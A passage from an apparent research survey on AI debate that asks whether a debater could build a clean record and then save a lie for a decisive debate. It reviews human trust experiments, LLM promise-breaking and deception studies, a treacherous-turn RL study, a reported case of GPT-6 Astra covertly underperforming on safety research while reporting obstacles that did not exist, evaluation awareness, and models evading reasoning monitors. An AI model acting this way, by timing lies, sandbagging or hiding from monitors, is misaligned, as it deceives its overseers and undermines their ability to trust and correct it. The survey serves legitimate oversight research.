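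Hiding the speaking order keeps the judge from trusting a debater because it spoke first, but the judge can still trust a particular debater if it recognises that debater by name or style. Assigning positions limits this trust too, because a debater that has to defend a wrong answer half the time can't build up much of a record for giving right ones. But the judge could then learn little about the debater's honesty from its record, as in the 2023 debates between people.

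Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the speaking order affects who wins. If reversing it makes a large difference, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. A developer could test for the effect of a debater's record in a similar way, by showing judges the same debate with the debaters' names swapped.

### Copies of one model

When one model plays both sides, as in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, its record in past debates can't help the judge choose between them. The judge would need separate records for roles, such as the first speaker or the critic, or for different versions of the model.

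*ARMS* (2025), a proposal for reputation scores in open-source software, addresses the same difficulty for AI agents that contribute code. It distinguishes between the model family, the deployed version, the program wrapped around the model, and the person or organisation operating it. A score is meaningful only if observers can reliably link an agent's contributions to one of these. The choice matters for debate because a false claim caused by faulty search software is evidence against the wrapper, while a deliberate lie is evidence against the model and possibly everything trained in a similar way.

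Copies of one model can share a record, which makes that record much longer. Suppose a dishonest model would tell the truth in 99.9% of routine debates, and the judge starts at even odds that the model is honest. Fifty clean debates by a single copy raise the probability of honesty only to 51%. If a thousand copies have fifty clean debates each, the judge can be practically certain that the model is honest. This assumes that the copies lie independently of one another. If every copy waits for a decisive debate to lie, all 50,000 clean debates are still no evidence of honesty, and the first copy to reach a decisive debate can lie to a judge who trusts it because of the other copies' records.

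By the same reasoning, one exposed lie may discredit all thousand copies. How strongly this deters a debater from lying depends on what it values. A debater that cares about the future of every copy would lose a thousand times as much from exposure as one that cares only about its own later debates. The harm to other copies would not deter a debater that cares only about the current verdict.

Shared records could also make opponents less willing to expose lies. In a zero-sum debate, a copy should expose its opponent's lie because doing so wins the debate. Kovařík and Carey expect collusion mainly where rewards are not zero-sum, for example where both debaters gain if both answers look good. A record that belongs to the model has the same effect, because the copy that exposes the lie wins one debate but damages the trust it will need in later ones. A debater rewarded only for the current debate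 would ignore that damage, while one with longer-term aims might stay silent.

Even copies that try to expose each other can miss mistakes they share. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents with the same training data and prompts tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A copy probably knows when its opponent is lying, because it has the same knowledge, but it is much less likely to notice an honest mistake that it would have made too. The judge might then see the model's lies get caught in routine debates and wrongly infer that its honest mistakes get caught as well.

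### New versions and new names

Mittal proposes that a change of model version should cancel all earlier evidence about an agent until someone tests it again. A less strict judge could discount the record gradually. Suppose fifty clean debates have made the judge 99.5% sure that a debater is honest, and each retraining has a 5% chance of replacing it with one that is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. The judge should then be 97% sure after one retraining and about 80% sure after ten.

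Frequent retraining, as in Buhl and colleagues' scheme, makes this a serious problem because, under Mittal's rule, no version would last long enough to build much of a record. A judge who wants a long record has to accept evidence about earlier versions.

An agent can also keep its name after the model behind it is replaced. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and code, so it remains the same agent when its operator swaps in a different language model. The definition addresses who may authorise the swap but leaves open whether the agent will behave as before. A judge who relied on the name could therefore trust a model that had never taken part in a debate.

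The opposite problem is a dishonest debater that drops its name after being exposed. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies AI agents that sell services in markets where a new identity is easy to get. In its model, a better reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also lets it steal more.

Suppose an agent earns a fee of 10% on the money it handles, could steal 50% of it, and would have to spend 100 to start again under a new name. If clients entrust it with 200, stealing brings in 80 more than honest work, which is less than the cost of starting again. If they entrust it with 1,000, stealing brings in 400 more, or 300 after paying to start again. Whether it then steals depends on how much future business it would lose and how quickly it could rebuild its reputation. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring agents to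 put up a deposit that grows with the amount they handle. In this example, a 40% deposit would cancel the immediate gain from stealing, whatever the amount.

Reputation could affect AI debaters in the same way. People would give their most important questions to the debater with the best record, so a debater may get a decisive debate because it is trusted. If a debater is caught lying, its developer could retrain it slightly and release it under a new version number. Judges can discourage this by giving new names very little trust, so that a debater loses a great deal by abandoning an old one. But honest newcomers would then start with very little trust too, and judges need to believe these opponents when a trusted debater finally lies.

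## Experiments with people: truth until the stakes rise

A debater gains by saving a lie for a high-stakes debate only if judges trust a clean record more than they should, and equilibrium theory assumes that they don't. Ettinger and Jehiel tested this assumption by having students play their version of Sobel's game for money. No other experiment with people comes as close to the situation of a judge who has watched one debater through several routine debates and must decide whether to believe it in a decisive one.

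### How the game worked

Ettinger and Jehiel ran the experiment in a Paris laboratory between 2007 and 2019. Most of the 417 participants were undergraduates. Each played either a sender, who corresponds to a debater, or a receiver, who corresponds to a judge.

The rules and payoffs followed the model described earlier, and the game lasted twenty periods. In each period, the sender sent a true or false message about whether a hidden state was 0 or 1. Before learning the state, the receiver reported how likely the message was to be false. Both sides knew that period 5 counted five times as much as any other period.

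In the standard version, ten receivers played against eight human senders and two machines that always told the truth. Everyone played five games, and the computer matched senders and receivers at random before each one, so a receiver had a one-in-five chance of facing one of the machines in any game.

Human senders could choose when to lie but not how often. At the start of a game, the computer gave each of them 9, 10 or 11 lies and enough true messages to make twenty in total. A sender who ran out of one kind had to send the other until the game ended. Ettinger and Jehiel fixed the number of lies to study their timing separately from people's reluctance to lie at all. The fixed number also let them truthfully tell receivers that human senders lied about half the time. They did not tell receivers what senders were paid for, because in real life people usually have to work out each other's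 motives from behaviour.

### Too much trust at the wrong moment

Human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in period 5 in 28% of their games, twice the 14% that equilibrium theory predicts. Senders who used this tactic earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, against 292 for those who lied earlier. At equilibrium, the two plans would earn the same.

The tactic worked because receivers didn't expect it. In the standard version, 212 of 500 games reached period 5 without a lie. Machines were the senders in 100 of these games, and nearly all of the 112 human senders lied in period 5. A period 5 message from a sender with a clean record was therefore false about 53% of the time, but receivers on average put the chance at about 29%.

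At other times, receivers were too suspicious. Their average doubt about a sender who had not yet lied was 33% in period 1 and fell slowly, although human senders seldom told their first lie in period 4. A sender who told the truth in period 5 was almost certainly a machine, yet average doubt never fell below 6%, even after 18 true messages. Receivers' trust grew gradually throughout the game, but it should have dropped sharply in period 5 and then risen to nearly 100%.

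Some receivers avoided this mistake. Ettinger and Jehiel looked at how receivers' doubt changed in the 212 games without an early lie. In 57% of them, the receiver became steadily more trusting through period 5, apart from small fluctuations. In 24%, the receiver became more trusting until period 4 and then turned cautious. The remaining receivers fitted neither pattern. Cautious receivers averaged 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for trusting ones.

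The scoring rule can produce a difference of this size. Suppose half of the messages in period 5 are false. A receiver who reports 50% doubt earns 375 points whether the message is true or false. One who reports 10% doubt earns 495 if the message is true and 95 if it is false, for an average of 295.

### Treating every period alike

To explain these results, Ettinger and Jehiel used the model from their earlier paper, *A Theory of Deception* (2010). In it, people know how others behave on average but not how that behaviour varies with the situation, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know. The model formalises what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Jehiel (2026) argues in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that such reasoning is likely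 in complex environments, where nobody could collect enough evidence to correct every possible mistake.

In the experiment, a coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes that they are equally likely to lie in every period. Four true messages in a row therefore raise the receiver's probability that the sender is a machine from 20% to 80%. The receiver expects a human's next message to be true half the time, so the receiver has 90% trust in the period 5 message. This is the Bayes' rule calculation for a debater with a fixed chance q = 0.5 of telling the truth. The arithmetic is correct, but senders who choose when to lie don't have a fixed q.

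A sophisticated receiver realises that some senders are waiting for period 5. Until then, this receiver reports the same doubt as a coarse receiver, so that a waiting sender doesn't notice the suspicion and change plans. The table shows how trust in a sender with a clean record should develop under each theory.

| Period | Trust at equilibrium | Coarse receiver's trust | Sophisticated receiver's trust |
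|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 65% | 90% | 50% |

Senders can be coarse too. A coarse sender doesn't see that a message affects later trust, and so tells the truth or lies at random. A sophisticated sender always saves the lie for period 5. One coarse sender in 32 would do the same by chance, so if β is the share of sophisticated senders, the tactic should appear in β + (1 − β)/32 of games. This equals 28% when β is about one quarter, so about three quarters of senders are coarse.

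Since Ettinger and Jehiel chose β to match the senders, a good fit there is weak evidence for the theory. The receivers provide a better test, with mixed results. If a quarter of receivers are also sophisticated, a quarter should turn cautious in period 5, and 24% did. But the other three quarters should have kept growing more trusting, and only 57% did. Average doubt in period 5 should also have been 20%, but receivers reported 29%.

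Some extra sessions give more direct support because receivers also estimated in each period whether they were facing a machine. Trusting receivers took a true message in period 4 as good evidence of a machine and considered one in period 5 no more informative. Cautious receivers hardly changed their estimates after a true message in period 4 but became much more confident that they faced a machine after one in period 5. They understood that a clean record means little until the sender has passed up its best opportunity to lie.

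### Changing the rules

Ettinger and Jehiel also ran several variants of the game:

| Version | Senders who saved the lie for period 5 | Equilibrium prediction | Receivers who turned cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| 10% of senders are machines | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Receivers know what senders are paid for | 19% | 14% | 25% |
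| No limit on the number of lies | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| Game ends after period 5 | 5% | 14% | 18% |

Fewer senders waited when the stakes in period 5 were higher, although the equilibrium model predicts that more would. The share who waited was nevertheless close to the model's prediction for those stakes. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the larger weight drew receivers' attention to period 5, and that senders expected this. If so, a judge who knows that a debate is decisive has some protection that the equilibrium model leaves out. The protection seems limited, because most receivers still did not become cautious.

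Halving the share of machines made little difference, although it should have made waiting much less attractive. Removing the limit on lies changed nothing either. Senders who were free to choose lied 46% of the time, and very few always told the truth. This is surprising because people in one-off experiments often tell the truth even when lying would earn them more. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, also found little of this honesty when the same people kept interacting. Honest advice could have been an equilibrium in their game, but players failed to agree on how to share the gains from honesty, so messages conveyed almost nothing. When players could coordinate on paying for information, honesty emerged.

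The version that ended after period 5 is the hardest to explain. In equilibrium theory, the last fifteen periods have no effect on the first five. Under the coarse-reasoning theory, they can have a small effect on earnings, but sophisticated senders should still wait until period 5 to lie. In the experiment, this tactic almost disappeared, and senders behaved as if they were tossing a coin each time. Only 25 of 240 senders reached period 5 without lying, and just 12 of those lied then, even though the game ended there.

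This version also had no limit on lies, but that can't explain the drop, since removing the limit from the longer game had no effect. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest, but don't test, that senders may be less likely to think receivers reason naively when the important period comes last. A change that should hardly have mattered cut the tactic from 28% to 5%, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often liars would wait in another setting.

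### Learning from a deception

Receivers learned from meeting a sender who had saved a lie, but not from playing the game in general. In the standard version, 56% of receivers were trusting in the first two games, and the same share were in the last two. But in the last two games, 30% of those who had previously been deceived in this way turned cautious in period 5, compared with 3% of the others. The samples were small, but because the computer matched players at random, being deceived probably caused the difference.

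Receivers learned faster when they knew that senders gained from misleading them. In the last two games of that version, 60% of previously deceived receivers became cautious, compared with 17% of the others. Senders who saved their lie until the stakes rose earned well in the first two games, but in the last three they earned no more than those who lied early.

An AI debater's judge might not get this kind of practice. Receivers in the experiment met a new sender every few minutes, and every game included the decisive period 5. If decisive debates are rare, the first lie saved for one may be the lie that does the damage. Ettinger and Jehiel also point out that newcomers keep replacing experienced people. They may know how often people lie overall without ever having seen a lie timed for a decisive moment.

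### AI advisers with a good record

Senders in the Paris game could only state that a number was 0 or 1, whereas a debater can argue. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied advisers who build a record through conversation. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The first four conversations gave the adviser a good or bad record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer.

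One of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues comes close to testing a saved lie. For the fifth conversation, they picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI model GPT-4.5 then argued for the wrong answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| What participants learned | Lie succeeded after four right answers | Lie succeeded after four wrong answers |
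|---|---|---|
| The correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. A dishonest adviser then has no reason to save a lie for later, because earlier lies don't reduce people's trust in it. With feedback, people became much harder for a bad adviser to fool. But an adviser that had told the truth until then could fool them more easily, and its lie succeeded 67% of the time instead of 38%. So checking a debater's routine claims can make a lie it has saved for later more effective.

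The AI's lies succeeded even more often when people were unsure of their answers. In another experiment with feedback, the fifth question was one participants had little confidence about. After giving four right answers, the AI persuaded 96% of the participants who had first answered the fifth question correctly to switch to the wrong answer.

Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones, using GPT-5 and participants recruited online, all of whom received feedback. An AI that had been right four times out of four persuaded people in 90% of final conversations, against 55% for one that had been right only twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. The human advisers often didn't know the subject and gave poor explanations even for correct answers, so people may not have given them credit for being right.

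People trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, so even a perfect record could add little. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start by trusting AI advisers and lose that trust when they see errors. On this view, a liar's early honesty mainly prevents a loss of trust, which is easier than earning trust from a sceptical judge, as the liar must in the economic models.

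Participants also struggled to tell deceit from error. When they knew the AI had been wrong four times, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. A judge who takes an exposed lie for an honest mistake may give the debater another chance.

These experiments had no decisive conversation with higher stakes, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. The researchers assigned the AI's position each time, so it didn't choose when to lie. The results show how people respond to a lie after a good record, but not whether an AI would choose to save a lie until the stakes were higher.

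### Warnings, rivals and larger prizes

People can pay attention to changes in an adviser's motives if they know to look for them. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, had 16 pairs of men play a guessing game of about 200 turns. In each pair, the player guessed the outcome of a lottery, and the adviser, who had better information, advised him. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player's final score was between 35 and 50, but the player needed more than 65 to earn any bonus. The adviser therefore had a reason to help at first and then to mislead. The researchers warned players that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change.

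Diaconescu and colleagues compared twelve models of how the players made their decisions. In the best-fitting model, players estimated both how accurate the advice currently was and how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing. They relied more on the first estimate when they thought his intentions were stable. But all the players received the warning, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. They also had many turns to notice a change and recover from it, whereas a decisive debate may allow only one.

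None of these experiments had stakes like those of a debate that outweighs everything before it. Participants in Paris earned about €15 on average for a session of around an hour and a half. Period 5 made up 21% of a standard game's total weight, and 34% in the version where it counted ten times as much. Lying early therefore remained a reasonable plan. The experiments don't show whether receivers would become more careful, or whether more senders would wait to lie, if the decisive period counted a thousand times as much.

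The Paris receivers also heard from only one sender, so nobody could challenge the lie in period 5 before they decided whether to believe it. A rival could have helped them if it was honest and they listened to it. But being ignored can change how an adviser behaves. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 120 participants advised a client on which of two urns held a coin, and the client could choose to follow someone else. The advisers generally overstated their confidence, and did so more when the client was ignoring them. An honest debater that keeps losing to a trusted opponent might exaggerate in the same way, which would damage its record before the judge most needed to believe it.

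## Experiments with language models: lying, trust and recognising tests

Some of the human senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment waited to lie until the period that counted most. No published experiment appears to have given a language model the same choice. The closest studies each cover part of this strategy, but none shows a model building trust in order to exploit it later. They examine whether models lie to partners who remember, whether trust helps a lie succeed, and whether a model can behave differently in certain cases without anyone noticing.

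### Promises over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents play the same game ten times. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan and announced to the others what it would do. After reading all the announcements, each agent chose its action, which could differ from what it had announced. Each agent then saw what the others had done and scored their trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and it saw these scores again when planning the next round. The researchers used six games and three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

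A model's honesty in one game was a poor guide to its honesty in another. GPT agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal, but they earn 2 points each if they all order it and 3 each if they all order the cheap one. GPT agents broke 15.3% of their announcements in Weakest Link, where effort reduces a player's own payoff and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude agents never broke an announcement in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. The rate for Llama agents ranged from 10.2% in a game about sharing a fishing lake to 98.6% in a game about visiting a bar that is fun only when fewer than half the players go.

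Some of these rates also changed a great deal between rounds:

| Model and game | Announcements broken in the first round | Announcements broken later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| GPT, Public Goods | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth round |
| Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% by the tenth round |
| Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 10% by the tenth round |
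| GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% throughout |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth round |

Most of the large changes were towards honesty, and trust usually rose too. In Public Goods, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pool, Claude agents' average trust in one another rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The agents may have become more honest because their partners kept a record. But Shi and colleagues did not run the games without trust scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the record from what the agents learned from each round's results.

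In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, about 90% of the announcements in groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents were false, because the agents promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced truthfully that they would order the expensive meal. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although the agents ordered the same meals as before and earned no more. Their promises had never changed what anyone ordered, so they lost nothing by becoming honest. Their honesty and the higher trust score are therefore weak evidence about what they would do if a lie could succeed.

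Llama agents did respond to promises, and the other models benefited. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents said they would order it too. It earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. The Llama agent saw after every round that the others had broken their word, but it still acted on their next promises.

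Agents sometimes break an announcement without trying to exploit anyone. In all-Llama groups playing the Diner's Dilemma, agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which earned them almost the full 3 points each.

Many of the broken announcements were planned. In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. But the plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

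Lying became more common over time only when GPT played the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT agents learned to take advantage of others who had shown they would volunteer. This only slightly resembles saving a lie for a decisive moment, because GPT had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke in this game, and no round mattered more than the others.

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the same six games only once, so they had no record to protect. The researchers wrote the models' announcements, and the models broke 56.6% of these promises, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. Comparing this figure with the rates in the ten-round study wouldn't show the effect of a record, because the models differed and the ten-round agents wrote their own announcements.

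Models also respond to the end of a game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a number. They do best together if both choose 3.75, but either can gain in the short run by choosing more. When the researchers made one agent's partner choose 5.6, the agent retaliated with 5.0, then returned to 3.75 once the partner backed down. But in a game with a fixed last round, an agent chose 5.25 in that round, the most profitable reply to a rival choosing 4.5. Game theory predicts this for any last encounter, so it isn't evidence that the agent was planning the move when it cooperated earlier.

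The closest experiment to a debater saving a lie until it has earned the judge's trust focuses on the agent being exploited. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tested whether an opponent programmed to cooperate for a while and then defect could exploit an agent that adjusts its trust as it plays. The agent lost some rounds and then stopped cooperating, which limited its losses. Every round had the same stakes, so losing a few did little harm, but losing a decisive debate would do more.

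### When lost trust has no consequences

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a working relationship in which only one side scores the other, unlike these games, where agents scored one another. One model acts as a consultant and completes 14 linked tasks for a start-up company. A second model supervises it, gives feedback and keeps a trust score that starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. Random events put the consultant under pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report is ready in two weeks. A third model then reads the whole history and marks the exchanges it judges deceptive.

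The researchers ran each of 11 models 20 times. The share of deceptive exchanges ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. The supervisor placed less trust in models that deceived more, and DeepSeek V3's average score was below −0.75. Differences in the quality of the work may explain some of this relationship, since a muddled report could seem both untrustworthy to the supervisor and deceptive to the auditor.

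This is better evidence that deception reduces trust in a model than that the prospect of losing trust prevents deception. The supervisor used a separate satisfaction score to decide whether a task was finished, so a consultant it distrusted could still complete its work. Models also often ignored the supervisor's feedback. After repeated warnings about its citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "internalized" the requirement but still cited documents incorrectly.

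Xu and colleagues also varied the pressure on two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o. Both deceived more often as the pressure rose from low to high, but under extreme pressure GPT-4o became more honest, often after generating reminders to be honest and reliable. A model that lied strategically would become less honest if it treated extreme pressure as a sign that the task was especially important.

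Most of the models that deceived their supervisor did so too often to build a good record first. A judge that could reliably check claims would soon learn to distrust them. The auditor found 7.1% more deception when it could read the whole history than when it saw only the step after each event, because some omissions and false statements came several exchanges after the event that prompted them.

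### What trust does for a lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that AI agents could deceive customers much more easily when the customers trusted them. In the study, 18 models worked as customer-service agents in cases where a written rule decided what the customer was owed, such as a refund to her card. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the rule required. They scored the agent for lying only if it had answered correctly, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for dishonesty. They then gave the agent a private business goal that favoured refusing the customer, but didn't tell it to lie.

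The customer was also a language model, GPT-4o-mini. It could look up the rule, and its trust in the agent affected how readily it did so. The researchers set its initial trust to one of three levels on a scale from 0 to 1. It then dealt with the same agent in 14 cases, remembering what had happened, and its trust rose or fell as the cases went on.

Some agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, almost never lied. The table covers the 11 models that lied in at least 20% of cases when the customer started with low trust.

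| Customer's starting trust | Cases in which the agent lied | Lies that succeeded | Lies that the customer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.20) | 38% | 18% | 72% |
| Medium (0.50) | 39% | 25% | 62% |
| High (0.85) | 37% | 58% | 32% |

The customer's initial trust hardly affected how often the agents lied, but it more than tripled how often their lies succeeded. An agent got away with a lie in about 7% of all cases when the customer started out distrustful and in about 22% when she started out trusting. Jones and colleagues found a similar effect with people who received feedback on an adviser's earlier answers.

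This result comes partly from how the researchers designed the customer. She behaves sceptically whenever her trust is below 0.60, so both the low-trust and medium-trust customers began as sceptics. That probably explains why success rises so sharply between medium and high trust. The 58% may also understate how well a first lie works on a trusting customer. If she catches one, her trust falls from 0.85 to about 0.37, so the agent tells its later lies to someone who is already suspicious.

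These agents didn't lie more to trusting customers, which a strategic liar would do. But they couldn't see the trust score and had to judge the customer's trust from her behaviour.

With small changes, this experiment could test for a saved lie directly. Suppose an agent starts with a distrustful customer and is honest in the first 13 cases, including seven in which it tells her what she is owed. Under the study's rule for updating trust, her score would rise from 0.20 to about 0.70, so she would no longer be sceptical in the last case. Claude Opus 4.8 told no lies to customers who started at 0.20, and their trust did rise to about 0.69 on average. But the last case was worth no more than the others, so the agents had little reason to save a lie for it.

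The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on selected conversations. Training it towards honesty made it lie less. Training it on conversations graded for deception didn't make it lie more often when it had a business goal, but its lies in ordinary conversations without such a goal succeeded more often. A judge who only counted a debater's lies could miss this change.

A debater may not need a good record to gain trust. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) chat for three turns before one tried to persuade the other. Models were easier to persuade after friendly conversation, even though the arguments stayed the same. Telling a model that it had worked with the other for a long time had a similar effect.

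Buyl and colleagues also gave the models an 18-question psychological test of how much one partner trusts another. The models' answers correlated weakly, or even strongly negatively, with how easily they changed their minds. A developer therefore can't find out how much a judge model trusts a debater just by asking it.

### Behaving well until the supervisor is gone

A debater that saves a lie for later has to change its behaviour when the opportunity comes. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) describes the TrojAI programme's failed attempts to produce this kind of change, called a treacherous turn, in game-playing agents through rewards alone.

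The main test uses a simple version of a *Legend of Zelda* game. A shopkeeper rewards the agent with hearts for collecting gems. The agent could get more hearts by killing the shopkeeper and using his heart machine, but for the first 100 steps its weapon hits only half the time, and it gets a large penalty for missing. After that, the weapon never misses. The agent therefore gets the most reward by working honestly for 100 steps and then attacking.

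The programmer Michaël Trazzi had earlier found that an agent could learn this plan with a simple form of Q-learning. But the agent had only memorised a sequence of moves, and it failed if it started from a different position. Ashcraft and colleagues then tried deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network and usually copes better with change. Their agents learned to collect gems and stopped exploring, so they never discovered that attacking later would earn them more.

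Language models might find the plan more easily than the game-playing agents, which had to discover it by trial and error. A language model was trained on many accounts of people who win trust and then betray it, so it could produce the plan without having tried it.

To train the behaviour directly, the researchers rewarded an agent for collecting gems in some games and for attacking in others where it had the perfect weapon from the start. When the agent later received the weapon partway through a game, it switched from collecting gems to attacking, as intended, in 88% of games. An agent that learned by copying an expert did so in 89%.

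In a second test, which needed even less preparation, the agent could take a forbidden shortcut to its goal and lost points for this only if a supervisor was present. The supervisor was present in half of the training games. The agent learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, and it made no mistakes in testing. Ashcraft and colleagues don't count this as a true treacherous turn, because the training rewarded bad behaviour whenever the supervisor was away. But debate training could accidentally reward bad behaviour in the same way if the judge can check only some kinds of claims and false claims of the other kinds often win.

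### Doing less on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its most capable models, GPT-6 Astra, was doing worse on safety research without telling its users. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how researchers noticed the model adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's automated monitors missed most of these cases.

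OpenAI then gave Astra coding tasks in two versions, one presented as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), the code differed only in its names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

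Astra's written reasoning explained only part of this gap. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also removed cases where Astra explicitly decided to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. In everyday use by OpenAI staff, Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests.

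OpenAI found no evidence that this behaviour was a strategic attempt to hide Astra's abilities or obstruct safety research, although it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in Astra's reasoning. Many of the safety tasks sounded questionable, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that Astra treated such tasks as dubious but avoided refusing them openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation.

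For a judge, the motive matters less than how poorly good work on one type of task predicted work on another. Someone who had seen only Astra's capabilities research would have expected too much from its safety research. The difference is also hard to detect without matched tasks. Even if every graded item were independent, an evaluator would need about 490 items of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level. A judge who sees only a few safety debates would have little chance of noticing it.

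Training may have encouraged the behaviour. The gap grew from close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning to 6 points. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in training gave better scores for quietly doing less than for openly refusing or helping fully. OpenAI couldn't establish whether this grader had caused the problem. A debate judge would create a similar incentive if it penalised debaters more for admitting that they were holding something back than for silently leaving it out.

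### Knowing when it is a test

Astra didn't need to know whether it was being tested to treat two kinds of task differently, but a strategic liar would benefit from knowing, as Kovařík and colleagues' coding-assistant example shows. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test.

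Training a model to behave better can also make it more aware that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions. After the training, the models took covert actions less often, but they more often mentioned being tested. The rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5% of samples for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Apollo acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from the models recognising the tests.

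Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention that it was being tested. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this awareness made Apollo's tests much less informative. Two months later, OpenAI reported even more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

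Evaluation awareness weakens one of the main ways of looking for hidden misbehaviour, which is to put a model in a realistic simulation and see what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, simulates work inside an AI company to test whether Claude models sabotage safety research. Evaluation awareness also casts some doubt on the results for the customer-service agents that never lied.

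A model may learn to recognise artificial test cases without being able to tell which real debate matters most. It may also be wrong about whether it is being tested, and counting how often it mentions tests doesn't measure how often it is right.

A judge who reads a debater's private reasoning might still miss a saved lie. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) says that models of this class could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI says it has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A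 lie prepared in advance might need very little reasoning.

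## What debate experiments show about judges

A judge that can't read a debater's private reasoning has to decide from the arguments, whatever it can check, and what it remembers about the debater. Most debate experiments remove memory because researchers want to measure the effect of a single debate. They hide the debaters' names, assign them answers to defend, or recruit a new judge for every debate. The results mostly show how judges treat claims from debaters they don't know, though in a few cases earlier debates may have influenced later verdicts.

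### Judges who came back

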